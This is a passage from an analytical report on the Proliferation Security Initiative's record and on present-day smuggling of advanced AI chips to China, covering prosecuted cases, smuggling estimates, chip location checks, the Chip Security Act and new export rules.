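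If these figures are right, there were about 15 interdictions a year in the nine months Rice chose, about 8 in the rest of the period up to July 2006, and about 7 from then until April 2009. Rice may have picked a busy period or counted more generously than the others. None of the three figures can be checked, so the decline may not be real. But training exercises also fell, from nine in 2004 to five in 2008, and the National Institute saw signs of "initiative fatigue" among the participants.

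### The five cases described in 2008

American officials finally gave some details at a conference in Washington in May 2008, where they presented five cases without naming the countries that had acted. Boese's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* summarises the cases.

| Date | Cargo and destination | What happened | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers for Iran's heavy-water reactor programme | A European government refused an export licence after an American tip | National law on exports to Iran |
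| November 2006 | Chromium-nickel steel plates, usable in missiles, from an Asian company to Iran | A third country stopped them and sent them back | UN Security Council Resolution 1696 |
| February 2007 | Eight vibration test systems and eight humidity chambers, made in the United States, for Syria | Port officials inspected and seized them, then returned them to the United States | None named |
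| April 2007 | Sodium perchlorate, an ingredient for rocket fuel, for Iran | The shipment was diverted to an Asian port, and the government there sent it back | Resolution 1737, which barred the buyer from receiving certain missile technology |
| June 2007 | Suspected missile cargo that a Syrian plane was to collect in North Korea | A country on the route refused to let the plane fly over, and the flight never took place | Resolution 1718 |

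Officials handled these cases at a licensing desk, in ports and in an air traffic office, where, as Bolton had predicted, governments have the most authority. None of the cases involved boarding a ship at sea.

The legal powers behind these stops varied. Resolution 1696 only called on states to prevent such transfers, so the country that stopped the steel plates presumably relied on its own customs or export law, as the port officials who seized the test equipment probably did. Resolutions 1718 and 1737 imposed obligations, but on every UN member, whether or not it had joined the PSI.

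Boese concludes that nobody can know whether governments would have stopped four of the five transactions without the PSI, because those four were already inconsistent with national or international law. His point is strongest for the coolers, since an American tip followed by a refused licence is ordinary export control. A refusal also achieves little if the buyer can go elsewhere, as Pakistan did for its Japanese lathes. Three of the other cargoes went back where they came from, and officials have not said whether the buyers found another supplier.

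In 2015 the Arms Control Association called the PSI instrumental in interrupting numerous transfers and illustrated this with the steel plates and sodium perchlorate cases, which were both more than eight years old by then.

### Two ships that turned back

The best-known PSI operation at sea involved the Light, a freighter that the United States suspected of carrying North Korean missile parts to Myanmar in 2011. The ship flew the flag of Belize, which had signed a boarding agreement in 2005. According to CSIS, Belize gave the Americans permission to board. The North Korean crew refused to let them, and the ship eventually turned back to North Korea.

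The boarding agreement gave the Americans legal authority they would otherwise have lacked, but they would have had to use force against a North Korean crew, and they chose not to. Years later, senior officials in Washington were still arguing about whether boarding North Korean ships could start a wider conflict. The Light delivered nothing on that voyage, but nobody outside North Korea saw what was in its hold or knows whether the cargo was later sent by another route.

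A similar case two years earlier had less to do with the PSI. In the summer of 2009, an American destroyer followed the Kang Nam 1, a North Korean freighter bound for Myanmar, until it also turned back. Valencia's *Interdiction* lists several explanations for its return. The head of the US Navy credited a new UN resolution, and at least three ports had refused the ship entry. Others suspected that Malaysia had blocked the payment at a Malaysian bank, or that North Korea had sent the ship as bait to embarrass the United States.

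In 2013 Panama stopped the Chong Chon Gang, a ship carrying Cuban arms hidden under sugar. The State Department has also presented this case in the context of the PSI. CSIS finds the connection tenuous because the ship was North Korean and its cargo was a proliferation matter only under UN sanctions. Panama had joined the PSI, but it could have searched a suspicious ship in its own waters without joining.

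### Why the figures are hard to judge

Secrecy makes it hard to tell how much the Initiative has stopped. It protects sources, and officials say some countries help only if their role stays secret. Partners also keep operations secret from one another, so even the American government does not have a complete count.

Officials also disagree about what counts as a success. One told a briefing in 2008 that it was when "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination". The former official who gave the figure of 50 counted only operations that the participants had consciously connected with the initiative. The first definition includes almost everything that customs officers in over 90 countries did against Iran, whether or not they had heard of the PSI. The second is better, but it relies on officials remembering whether they had the PSI in mind at the time.

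The number of interdictions is hard to judge without knowing how many shipments got through. Most of the known PSI cases concern missile parts and industrial equipment, and nobody has published an estimate of how many shipments of those goods were missed. Valencia compares the 30 interdictions in three years with a Stanford database's average of 65.5 nuclear trafficking incidents a year, which would put the PSI's share at about 15 per cent. The comparison is weak because the database covers the theft and smuggling of nuclear and radioactive material.

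It is also unclear how many interdictions governments would have carried out without the PSI. An American official told Arms Control Today in 2006, "We have been doing interdictions for a long time", and called the PSI a better way of doing it. Spain had helped to stop the So San before the initiative existed. Many later operations also had the backing of a UN resolution, and Valencia complains that governments cite the PSI or the resolutions as it suits them.

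Reports by a UN panel of experts used to provide an independent public record on North Korea. Russia, a PSI member since 2004, vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024.

### What evidence would show an effect

One way to test the PSI's effect is to compare how countries that joined in different years handled requests for help before and after joining. Comparing seizures before and after 2003 would not be enough, because a rise could mean more smuggling or better intelligence. If the PSI works as its supporters claim, countries should agree to requests more often and answer them faster once they join. Foreign ministries have dated cables that could settle this, but few would be willing to release them.

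Smugglers' behaviour may also provide evidence of the PSI's effect. If the PSI raised their costs, Iranian buyers should have paid more for the same goods or used longer routes, and suspect cargo should have moved from the ports and flags of members to those of non-members.

No published study appears to have made any of these comparisons. In 2007 Congress passed a law directing the administration to act on recommendations that Congress's audit office, the GAO, had made in 2006, according to GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2008). In *Proliferation Security Initiative* (March 2012), GAO was still calling for steps to measure results.

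The National Institute's study comes closest to showing an effect, because its researchers interviewed officials from several governments. It reports that smugglers were giving up practices that exposed them to boarding, such as using stateless ships and calling at members' ports. That would be good evidence, but the study gives no figures. CSIS found after 2018 that ships linked to North Korea still commonly claimed false flags, which may make them stateless in law. At least some smugglers evidently felt little pressure to change.

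### Where the initiative does not reach

Cirincione and Williams (2005), in *Putting PSI into Perspective*, thought the PSI useful against large shipments, such as a boatload of centrifuges, but of little use against a suitcase of plutonium. They imagined centrifuge parts travelling from Malaysia through Dubai to Iran on a Colombian ship. Because none of the countries involved was then a core participant, Cirincione and Williams concluded that the initiative could not legally stop the shipment. This slightly overstates the problem, since Dubai could have searched the cargo under its own laws and Colombia could have consented to a boarding, though neither had promised to. Colombia and the United Arab Emirates have since joined, which closes much of that gap.

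A ship's flag can still make it hard to board. By 2007 the core participants and the countries with boarding agreements accounted for perhaps 70 per cent of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, according to Valencia. That figure overstates the coverage, because a smuggler needs only one ship and can choose it from the other 30 per cent. North Korea and Iran can also use their own ships and refuse any request to board them.

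Aircraft are harder to catch than ships because a flight leaves only hours to act. Refusing overflight rights works only if the plane has no other route. In August 2008, at American request, India blocked a North Korean plane from taking cargo to Iran. In December 2009, Thai officials seized a large load of North Korean arms at Bangkok airport after an American tip. India was not a member of the PSI, so a country could evidently give this kind of help without joining.

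North Korea's overland trade depends mostly on China. Its only other land borders are with Russia and South Korea, and a lorry that crosses from China meets only Chinese and North Korean officials. The shortest air routes from North Korea to Iran and Syria also cross China.

China has never joined the initiative, partly because of legal objections and partly because of the Yinhe, a Chinese ship that the United States accused in 1993 of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. Other false alarms include the Mu San, a North Korean ship that India searched in August 2009 without finding anything illegal. China does sometimes help. American officials described it as useful on interdictions in 2006, and it later seized a shipment of vanadium, a metal used in strong steels, on its way to North Korea. But it decides case by case, which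 it can do without endorsing the initiative.

In 2015, India, Pakistan, Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia were also still outside the PSI. The United States had made some countries more reluctant to join by using it against Iran, North Korea and Syria but not against friends such as India and Pakistan.

The initiative did not stop its two main targets, Iran and North Korea. Cirincione and Williams judged in 2005, only two years after it began, that it had had no impact on either country, and both went on to build up their enrichment programmes. Both might have moved faster without the PSI, but they already had Khan's designs when it began, and much of what they needed afterwards was ordinary industrial material that many countries could supply.

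### The case that it raises costs

The PSI's defenders reply that it was never supposed to stop everything. American officials told Boese and others in 2008 that its value lay in what participants could do, and that as those abilities grew, smugglers would have fewer safe channels and higher costs. Bolton had gone further in 2004, predicting that the PSI would shut down the ability of companies and individuals to engage in the trade.

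The National Institute also counts shipments that were never sent as successes. It compares the PSI to nuclear deterrence in the Cold War, where success also meant that something did not happen. This is a fair description of the Syrian flight, because a specific planned trip was abandoned. It is much weaker as a general defence of the PSI, because a year with few interdictions could then count as a success just as easily as a year with many.

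The study's best evidence is that the PSI seems to have shortened one step in diverting the BBC China. A German official told the researchers that his government agreed to the diversion without going through any particular decision process, because it had just committed itself in Paris to exactly this sort of action. This is one anonymous recollection, given more than five years after the event, in a study by the initiative's founders. It is still plausible, because an official who already has a policy and a telephone number can save a day or two.

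The PSI also encouraged some members to change their laws, and Singapore is a prime example, according to the study. These legal changes may matter more than the seizures, since a better export law works even when no foreign government sends a tip. The 37 exercises that members had held by mid-2009 are weaker evidence, because they don't show whether governments would act on a real request.

American financial measures outside the PSI also added to smugglers' costs. In 2005 President Bush ordered officials to freeze the assets of foreign companies connected with proliferation, and in 2008 the Treasury sanctioned Iran's national shipping line and 18 affiliates. Washington urged PSI members to adopt similar measures, but a diplomat said in 2006 that the idea had made little progress because members' legal and financial systems differed so much.

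The moderate version of the defenders' case therefore seems right. The PSI probably speeds up help from governments that are already willing to give it, and it costs little. There is no good evidence that it has made Iran or North Korea much less able to buy what they want.

### Membership and activity in 2025 and 2026

The number of endorsing states rose from 11 in 2003 to 95 in May 2009 and 103 in 2015. The U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Asia-Pacific Exercise Rotation Joint Statement* (2022) reported 107 in August 2022. The number was 116 in 2025 and had not changed by June 2026. China was not on the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024).

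Members still train together. In April 2025 representatives of 14 states met at the French naval base in Toulon, where French sailors, soldiers and customs officers practised stopping a suspect ship, according to the Proliferation Security Initiative's *2025 PSI Golden Isles exercise held in France* (2025). The initiative's *PSI Statements and Press Releases* also lists regional meetings that year for the Balkans and for the Nordic and Baltic countries.

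The largest of these 2025 events for which numbers are available was Pacific Shield, held in Tokyo from 2 to 4 December with experts from 26 countries. The *APER Joint Statement* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes drills off the Boso Peninsula by Japanese, Australian, South Korean and American forces. Participants also discussed cryptocurrency payments and transfers of technology that involve no physical cargo. Boarding ships does little to stop either. Participants promised to enforce the UN resolutions on North Korea and the recently restored ones on Iran. New Zealand offered to host the next exercise in 2026.

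The Congressional Research Service noted in 2018 that successive US administrations had supported the PSI. The United States was still involved in June 2026, when it and Norway hosted a meeting in Oslo for more than 60 officials from 13 countries. National Defense University's *NDU Facilitates Counterproliferation Tabletop Exercise During Nordic-Baltic PSI Engagement in Norway* (2026) presents such meetings as a way of "sharing the burden" and making America safer. In 2009, Barack Obama wanted to turn the PSI into a durable international institution. The United States now seems to have the more modest aim of getting allies to do more of the work.

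### Who made the recent seizures

On 19 April 2026, American forces boarded and seized the Touska, an Iranian container ship, off Iran's south-eastern coast. The seizure had little to do with the PSI. The United States was blockading Iran, although a ceasefire in the war had begun on 8 April. According to Xinhua's *Iran to pursue U.S. seizure of commercial ship during truce* (2026), the head of Iran's national shipping line said the Americans had hit the engine room and taken 28 crew members hostage. He said the ship was carrying medicines and called the seizure a war crime.

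The United States appears to have acted alone, under the law of naval warfare. A lawful blockade lets a navy capture any ship that tries to break it, whatever its cargo and without the flag state's consent. PSI members have no such power in peacetime, and Iran would not have consented to a boarding. Iran says the issues it will take to international courts include whether the blockade was lawful and whether it could continue during a ceasefire.

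Indonesia made another large seizure on 7 November 2026. Barua (2026), in *Indonesia seizes Bangladesh-bound ship with 405 tonnes of missile grade chemicals*, reports that a naval patrol noticed the Star Line, a freighter from China, outside its designated route as it stopped to refuel off Sumatra. Fifteen of its 36 containers held sodium perchlorate, the same chemical an Asian port had sent back in 2007. The 405 tonnes could make about 390 tonnes of ammonium perchlorate, the main ingredient of many solid rocket fuels. It would be premature to call this an Iranian shipment, because the declared destination was Bangladesh and the chemical has ordinary industrial uses.

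The ship flew the flag of Comoros, which was not on the PSI's list in 2024 either. But the Indonesians found it in their own waters and could search it under their own law. Indonesia has historically opposed the PSI, and the reported trigger was an alert patrol, with no mention of a foreign tip. Indonesia had also detained the Wise Honest, a North Korean ship carrying 25,500 tons of coal, in April 2018. In that case it received information from another country, and a UN resolution banned the cargo.

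The UN resolutions are also the basis for much of the naval work against North Korea. The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Conducts UN Patrol Targeting North Korean Sanctions Avoidance* describes a three-month deployment by New Zealand's navy to help enforce them. New Zealand is one of the PSI's more active members, but this patrol supported UN sanctions.

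## Smuggling of AI chips as a present-day supply network

The closest present-day counterpart to Khan's network is the illegal trade in AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. As of late 2026, the United States requires a licence to send the most advanced chips to China, to most buyers in five countries it regards as likely transit points, and to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It aims to keep China behind in a military and economic race as much as to make AI safe, so a smuggled chip does not in itself amount to dangerous AI.

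The United States also allows some chip sales to China. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the administration has approved very large sales to Chinese companies. The centrifuges that reached Libya were all for a weapons programme, but a chip that reaches China without a licence may do the same work as one that arrived legally.

### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 the U.S. Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and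 H200 AI chips. They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme, and the chips went to mainland China, Hong Kong and other places.

The department did not give the number of chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions a smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million Chinese order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, Hsu's $160 million would come to about 3,200 chips.

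Charges against two other men describe the rest of the chain, though these were still only allegations when the department announced them. Fanyue Gong owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan ran the American subsidiary of a large IT company in Beijing. Prosecutors allege that straw buyers ordered the chips, claiming they were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. They say the chips went to several warehouses in the United States, where Gong's workers replaced Nvidia's labels with ones naming an invented company, SANDKYAN. The export papers allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts, much as the manifest of the BBC China had listed "used machine parts".

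Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips on behalf of a logistics company in Hong Kong, and agreed that they should be told not to mention China. After federal officers detained some of the equipment, prosecutors say, he discussed what story his company could tell to get it back.

The department did not say in its announcement how investigators first noticed the network. Over the whole investigation, they seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Even if all of that came from Hsu's part of the business, most of his chips probably left the country.

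### The Super Micro servers

A much larger case concerns Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Fortune (2026) reports that the servers contained H200s and the newer B200s, and that nobody has accused the company itself of wrongdoing.

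The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To get the orders past Super Micro's compliance staff, the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false papers that named Company-1 as the end user.

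Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department does not say that all of them went to China, though press reports, including Fortune's, often give $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods. The department's only firm figure is for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China. At $50,000 a chip, $510 million would be about 10,000 chips and $2.5 billion about 50,000. The true numbers may be lower, because B200s cost more than H100s.

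The AI Diffusion Rule may explain the timing of the $510 million. The rule, which the Biden administration had issued that January, would have extended licensing to most of the world from 15 May 2025. Anyone planning to send servers through Southeast Asia therefore had reason to do so before that date.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro audited its customer in August 2025 and that its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say that the real servers were already in China and that the auditors had been looking at non-working replicas. On 18 December 2025, the day before a Commerce Department inspection, security cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing replicas again. They loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to the replicas. Sun then allegedly answered the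 inspectors' questions while pretending to work for Company-1's law firm.

The department did not explain how this investigation began either. The camera footage is strong evidence of the deception, but most of the alleged shipments were already months old when it was filmed. The August audit had failed because the auditors relied on counting boxes and reading labels, and apparently did not switch on any of the servers.

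Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) says he entered the plea on a Thursday (8 October), while EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. The agreement requires him to give information and testify if prosecutors ask. His plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed but does not settle what Liaw and Chang did.

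| Defendant | Case | Plea or charge | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | Gatekeeper | Pleaded guilty, October 2025 | Hsu faced up to 10 years |
| Yuan | Gatekeeper | Charged with conspiring to break export law | Arrested November 2025, faced up to 20 years |
| Gong | Gatekeeper | Charged with conspiring to smuggle | Arrested December 2025, faced up to 10 years |
| Sun | Super Micro | Pleaded guilty, October 2026 | Home detention, sentencing due 8 September 2027 |
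| Liaw | Super Micro | Pleaded not guilty | Due in court 3 May 2027 |
| Chang | Super Micro | Charged, March 2026 | At large in Taiwan |

### Other routes to China

Malaysia, where Khan's network had its centrifuge casings made, appears again as a transit country. On 1 October 2026 federal officers arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). The alleged route ran through Malaysia and Singapore on false papers, according to *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026). EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which such papers looked valid when the goods left, because exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not need a licence at the time. An exporter who named a buyer in Malaysia therefore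 did not have to apply for one, and no official had a reason to check the buyer.

Prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, say that one front company that bought chips, Janford Realtor, was an estate agency that had never completed a property deal. In Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. If each server held the usual eight chips, that is about 600 chips. Singapore charged three people with fraud in 2025 over servers worth $390 million.

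A company can also buy chips legally inside the United States, because a domestic sale is not an export. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), which summarises an investigation by CBS News, reports that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Whether such a deal breaks the rules depends on its date and who ends up using the chips.

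Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, has attracted the most political attention. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion of routing Nvidia chips to China, and the case later moved to the Justice Department (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026). No charges were public by 1 December 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, 2026). After 11 hours of questions, he conceded that some of Nvidia's chips had ended up there but said the company had not known (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the company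 had been told.

Nvidia may plausibly not have known about the smuggling in the Super Micro case, because the chips were in Super Micro's servers and the alleged culprits included a Super Micro director. That would be less plausible if the chips had gone through a large Nvidia customer that investigators had already asked about. SCOPE, the Malaysian factory that machined parts for Khan, could honestly have failed to recognise a centrifuge casing, but Nvidia knows what its chips are for and could only have been mistaken about where they were going.

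### How many chips reach China

The CNAS report of June 2025 estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The figures come from a Monte Carlo simulation by Erich Grunewald and Timothy Fist, in which a computer picks a plausible value at random for each unknown quantity, calculates the total, and repeats the process many times.

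The model covers two smuggling methods. In the first, shell companies in third countries buy fairly small quantities of chips from resellers and send them on. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud-computing companies as fronts, which buy large quantities directly from chip makers or server builders and re-export some of the chips. Grunewald and Fist took inputs such as the number of these cloud companies and the size of their orders from reported cases where they could, and otherwise had to guess.

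The range is wide largely because the estimate multiplies such inputs together. If the number of front companies, the size of their orders and the share they send on could each be half or double the best guess, the total could be anything from an eighth of the central figure to eight times as much, a 64-fold range. The simulation narrows this somewhat, since the three guesses are seldom all wrong in the same direction. But a large front company that no journalist has found could still add thousands of chips.

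CNAS compared the result with two other rough figures. The founder of a Chinese start-up estimated in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. Neither figure is strong evidence. Dealers may advertise chips they do not have, or several dealers may advertise the same chips, and CNAS calls the listings patchy and probably unreliable.

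The Super Micro case is a better check on the estimate because prosecutors brought it nine months after the estimate came out. Company-1 allegedly operated like the cloud fronts in the model, buying directly from a server builder and passing the goods on. If it bought some 50,000 chips over two years and only a fifth of them went to China in 2024, it alone would account for the model's lowest total. The bottom of the range therefore looks too low, if the charges are broadly true. The case is less useful for checking the median, since prosecutors allege that the scheme grew more brazen over time and their only firm figure is for 2025.

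The median estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about 10 per cent of the computing power China acquired in 2024 for training AI models, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent, and 6 per cent of the computing power for running them. The rest came from Huawei's chips and from the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that was legal to export to China until April 2025. CNAS expected the smuggled share to grow once the H20 was restricted. Washington's later approval of large sales to Chinese companies will have tended to reduce it.

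Connecting smuggled chips to particular Chinese models is harder. CNAS looked at 22 notable models developed entirely in China for which the hardware is known, and only two had been trained on Chinese chips. This suggests that Chinese developers depend heavily on foreign hardware, but the other 20 models could have been trained without smuggled chips. Nvidia legally sold less powerful versions of its chips in China for much of that period, and developers could rent computing power abroad.

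### More inspectors and paid informants

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the export rules, is small for the task. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. In 2025 the White House asked Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million. CNAS supported the increase and suggested requiring exporters to notify BIS whenever controlled chips go abroad or change owners there.

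More inspectors would find more of the empty warehouses and fake companies. They would also need different inspection methods, because the dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly passed one audit and needed only new stickers for the next inspection.

Informants might be a cheaper way to uncover smuggling. Brokers, packers, drivers and accountants all handle the goods or the paperwork, and any of them could report a scheme. A bipartisan bill introduced in the Senate in April 2025 would pay them to do so. CNAS's model is the programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. The commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty and has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011. CNAS thinks several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of over $200 million, so an informant might receive $20 million to $60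 million. By comparison, the CIA's contract with the Tinners, its informants in Khan's network, was worth $1 million. However, the reward depends on the government collecting the penalty, which it can do from an American server company but is unlikely to manage with a shell company in Kuala Lumpur.

CNAS also wants Congress to let private individuals sue violators and keep part of the money recovered. It wants intelligence agencies to prioritize chip smuggling and share what they learn with BIS.

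### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Remote checks of a chip's location would defeat many of these tricks, because a dummy server cannot answer an electronic query. In one method, a computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives after *t* milliseconds can be at most 100*t* kilometres away. If a computer in Singapore receives a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. A reply from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, some 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least about 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer.

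The reply must carry a digital signature that only that chip can produce, or another machine could answer in its place. Smugglers may also keep a chip offline. BIS would then learn from the missed checks which chip had disappeared and who had bought it, but this would not bring the chip back. CNAS thinks BIS could start without a new law, by making export licences conditional on foreign owners regularly proving that their chips are outside China.

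The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require something of this sort for exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three options in the draft: location signals, inspections of the building or a statement from the company. These differ greatly in strength. Both prosecuted schemes relied on false statements about the end user, and the dummy servers were meant to deceive inspectors. Since the Commerce Department would choose among the options, the law could turn out to be strict or have almost no effect.

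Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) criticises the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 because it specifies only "periodic" audits. Owners who know the date can prepare, so Rehman wants inspections to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear safeguards. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the hair dryer in the warehouse supports the argument. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require the checks, and Rehman notes that the original version had shorter deadlines.

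The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. Since the committee vote, its supporters have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. It is one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China that members of his committee want in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The group presumably includes the Chip Security Act, so the act's chances look better than they did in the spring, though negotiators could still drop or weaken it.

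The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is still believable, because Nvidia announced a monitoring tool in December 2025 that can indicate which country a customer's chips are in.

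It is still fair to object that the tool is untested, because one that works for customers monitoring their own chips may not work against owners trying to spoof it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a valid licence before it could connect. That would make a smuggled chip much less useful to its buyer, whereas a location check only reports it missing. Data centres abroad would also need continuing American permission to run, which could drive some customers to other suppliers.

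### Rented chips and the five countries

A Chinese company that can rent chips does not need to smuggle them. At a hearing on 3 December, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check would not detect this use, because the chips never enter China.

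The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, is meant to close this route. It requires anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips to have a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Recommendation systems for online shops and social networks are exempt.

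Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as a "total processing performance" of 12 million. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule adds together data centres that are linked to work as one. It seems to allow a Chinese company to rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers, although training one large model across them would be awkward.

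Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The law firm says some of the bureau's claims about whether such arrangements were legal before the rule are contestable. Companies that signed rental contracts believing they were lawful have a reasonable complaint.

The same rule introduces a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A smuggler who names a buyer in Malaysia now needs an American official to approve that buyer. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Given what CBS found about Chinese-owned companies in the United States, the exemption will work only if BIS checks who really owns the buyer.

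Buyer countries have successfully resisted such controls before. American partners, allies and the industry protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The new rule formally abolishes the old one and singles out five countries instead. Companies from these countries can fairly object that they now need permission for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without a licence. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion. This is a much tougher approach than the Proliferation Security Initiative's voluntary promises. Singapore was reviewing the rule in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

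## Which lessons of the Khan case carry over to dangerous AI

Smugglers move chips much as Khan's network moved centrifuge parts, but chips are only one of the things needed to build or run a dangerous AI. Governments worry most about models that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into vital computer systems, and models that their own developers might fail to control. Besides chips, a network could supply a finished model, the methods for training one, experienced staff, or rented time on somebody else's chips, and customs officers can do little about most of these.

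### Seven features of the Khan case

Seven features of Khan's trade could have helped break it up or limit its harm. Some of them also apply to AI, mostly to chips.

| Feature | Effect on the Khan network | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bulky goods | Gave investigators a ship to divert and parts to confront Libya with | Chips do, models and methods do not |
| Few skilled suppliers | Libya's order stalled because nobody could make the rotors | Yes, for advanced chips and for training the best models |
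| Need for tacit knowledge | Kept Libya from using what it had bought | Yes for training a leading model, much less for running a copy |
| A state buyer who could bargain | Libya gave up its programme and exposed its suppliers | Sometimes, but not if the buyer is a terrorist group |
| A hub state open to pressure | Pakistan confined Khan and Malaysia detained Tahir | Yes for chips and data centres, but a file needs no hub |
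| A treaty against the trade | Put Libya in breach of a promise and gave inspectors a role | No |
| Time to watch before acting | The CIA spent almost six years on the network | Some for chips, hardly any for a stolen model |

The supply of chips is more concentrated than the supply of centrifuge parts was. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives a range of 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. If one country refused to let Khan's brokers buy an aluminium casing, they could order it from a workshop in another. Smugglers can't order an H100 from another manufacturer, so they have to get chips that Nvidia or a server builder has already sold. The seller therefore has a chance to check the first buyer.

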